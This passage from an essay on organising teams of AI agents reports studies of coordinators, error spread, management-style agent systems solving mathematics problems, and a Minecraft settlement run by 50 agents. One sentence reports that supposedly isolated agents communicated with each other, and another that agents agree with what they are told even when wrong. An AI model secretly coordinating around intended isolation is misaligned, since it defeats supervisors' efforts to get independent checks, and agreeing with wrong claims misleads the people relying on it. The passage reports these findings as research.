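These agents were fairly weak by today's standards, and the experts studied records of existing systems instead of varying one feature at a time. Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested single agents and four kinds of team in 180 combinations of team, model and task, with the same tools and similar budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions separately, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than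 a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

The coordinator also limited the spread of mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, but only about fourfold with a coordinator. This is some evidence that an AI integrator can be useful even if it is no more capable than the agents it coordinates. An integrator may not help with a problem that is one long argument, because each handover loses information and working in parallel gains little.

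Newer models seem to need good organisation too. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 23 of the hardest problems from a set based on research mathematics. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a system the researchers designed using ideas from human management solved 78%. They had noticed that a simple team tends to get stuck on one line of reasoning, so their system explores alternatives first, then has a team check each promising answer.

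These percentages correspond to only 8, 13 and 18 solutions. Five more solutions could be partly luck, but an increase from 8 to 18 is harder to explain that way. In another experiment, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents as one group or as several separate teams. The better arrangement gained up to 13 percentage points, but which one was better depended on the task. People running human organisations have found this too, so there may be no single best way for an agent to integrate the work of others.

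Lattimer and colleagues also list some ways agents differ from employees. Besides sharing mistakes when they share a model, agents tend to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong. An ATLAS review panel of ten such agents might therefore ask far fewer nasty questions than ten physicists with rival designs to defend. But a manager can return a team of agents to an earlier point and let it try something else, which Oppenheimer could not do with his chemists.

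A supervisor who wants independent opinions also has to make sure the agents are really separate, since METR found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other.

### Goals that a computer cannot check

Mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, welcomed Anthropic's version as an achievement. But he said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Lean can check millions of lines of proof, but it doesn't identify which ones contain an interesting idea.

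Many other goals lack even a standard for correctness. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI systems do on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, progress on proofs and programs will be a poor guide to how well agents can plan a hospital or decide which experiment to build next.

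A small experiment suggests what integration can look like without a checker. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents, also running GPT-6.1 Sol, that spent three hours in the computer game Minecraft with the goal "Build a thriving civilization." Minecraft players have to gather materials, find food and build shelter. The agents had a directory of names, shared file storage and private messaging. In the first 90 seconds, they cut down almost every tree within reach.

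An agent called Ada came first in the directory, and the others began to ask her for approval. She wrote a plan for the settlement and put it where everyone could read it. The agents drew up rules, issued permits, appointed operators and kept a ledger of rations. They sent about 5,900 messages, roughly one per agent every minute and a half. They were short of food and lived in crowded shelters throughout the run.

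They had a leader, a shared plan and plenty of communication, much like the team that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But that team could check each piece of work in Lean, which can't check whether time spent on a ration ledger would have been better spent growing wheat. Ada became the leader because of the order of a list, whereas Gorenstein became the coordinator of the classification because he knew the subject. Even he needed other people to discover that a part was missing.

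A single three-hour game proves little about agents in general, and 50 people who had just met might not have done much better. The agents would probably have produced more food if someone had given them a measure to aim for, such as stored food per person, because they could then have compared farming with paperwork. But whoever chose the measure would have had to decide how much food a thriving civilization needs and what else it needs.
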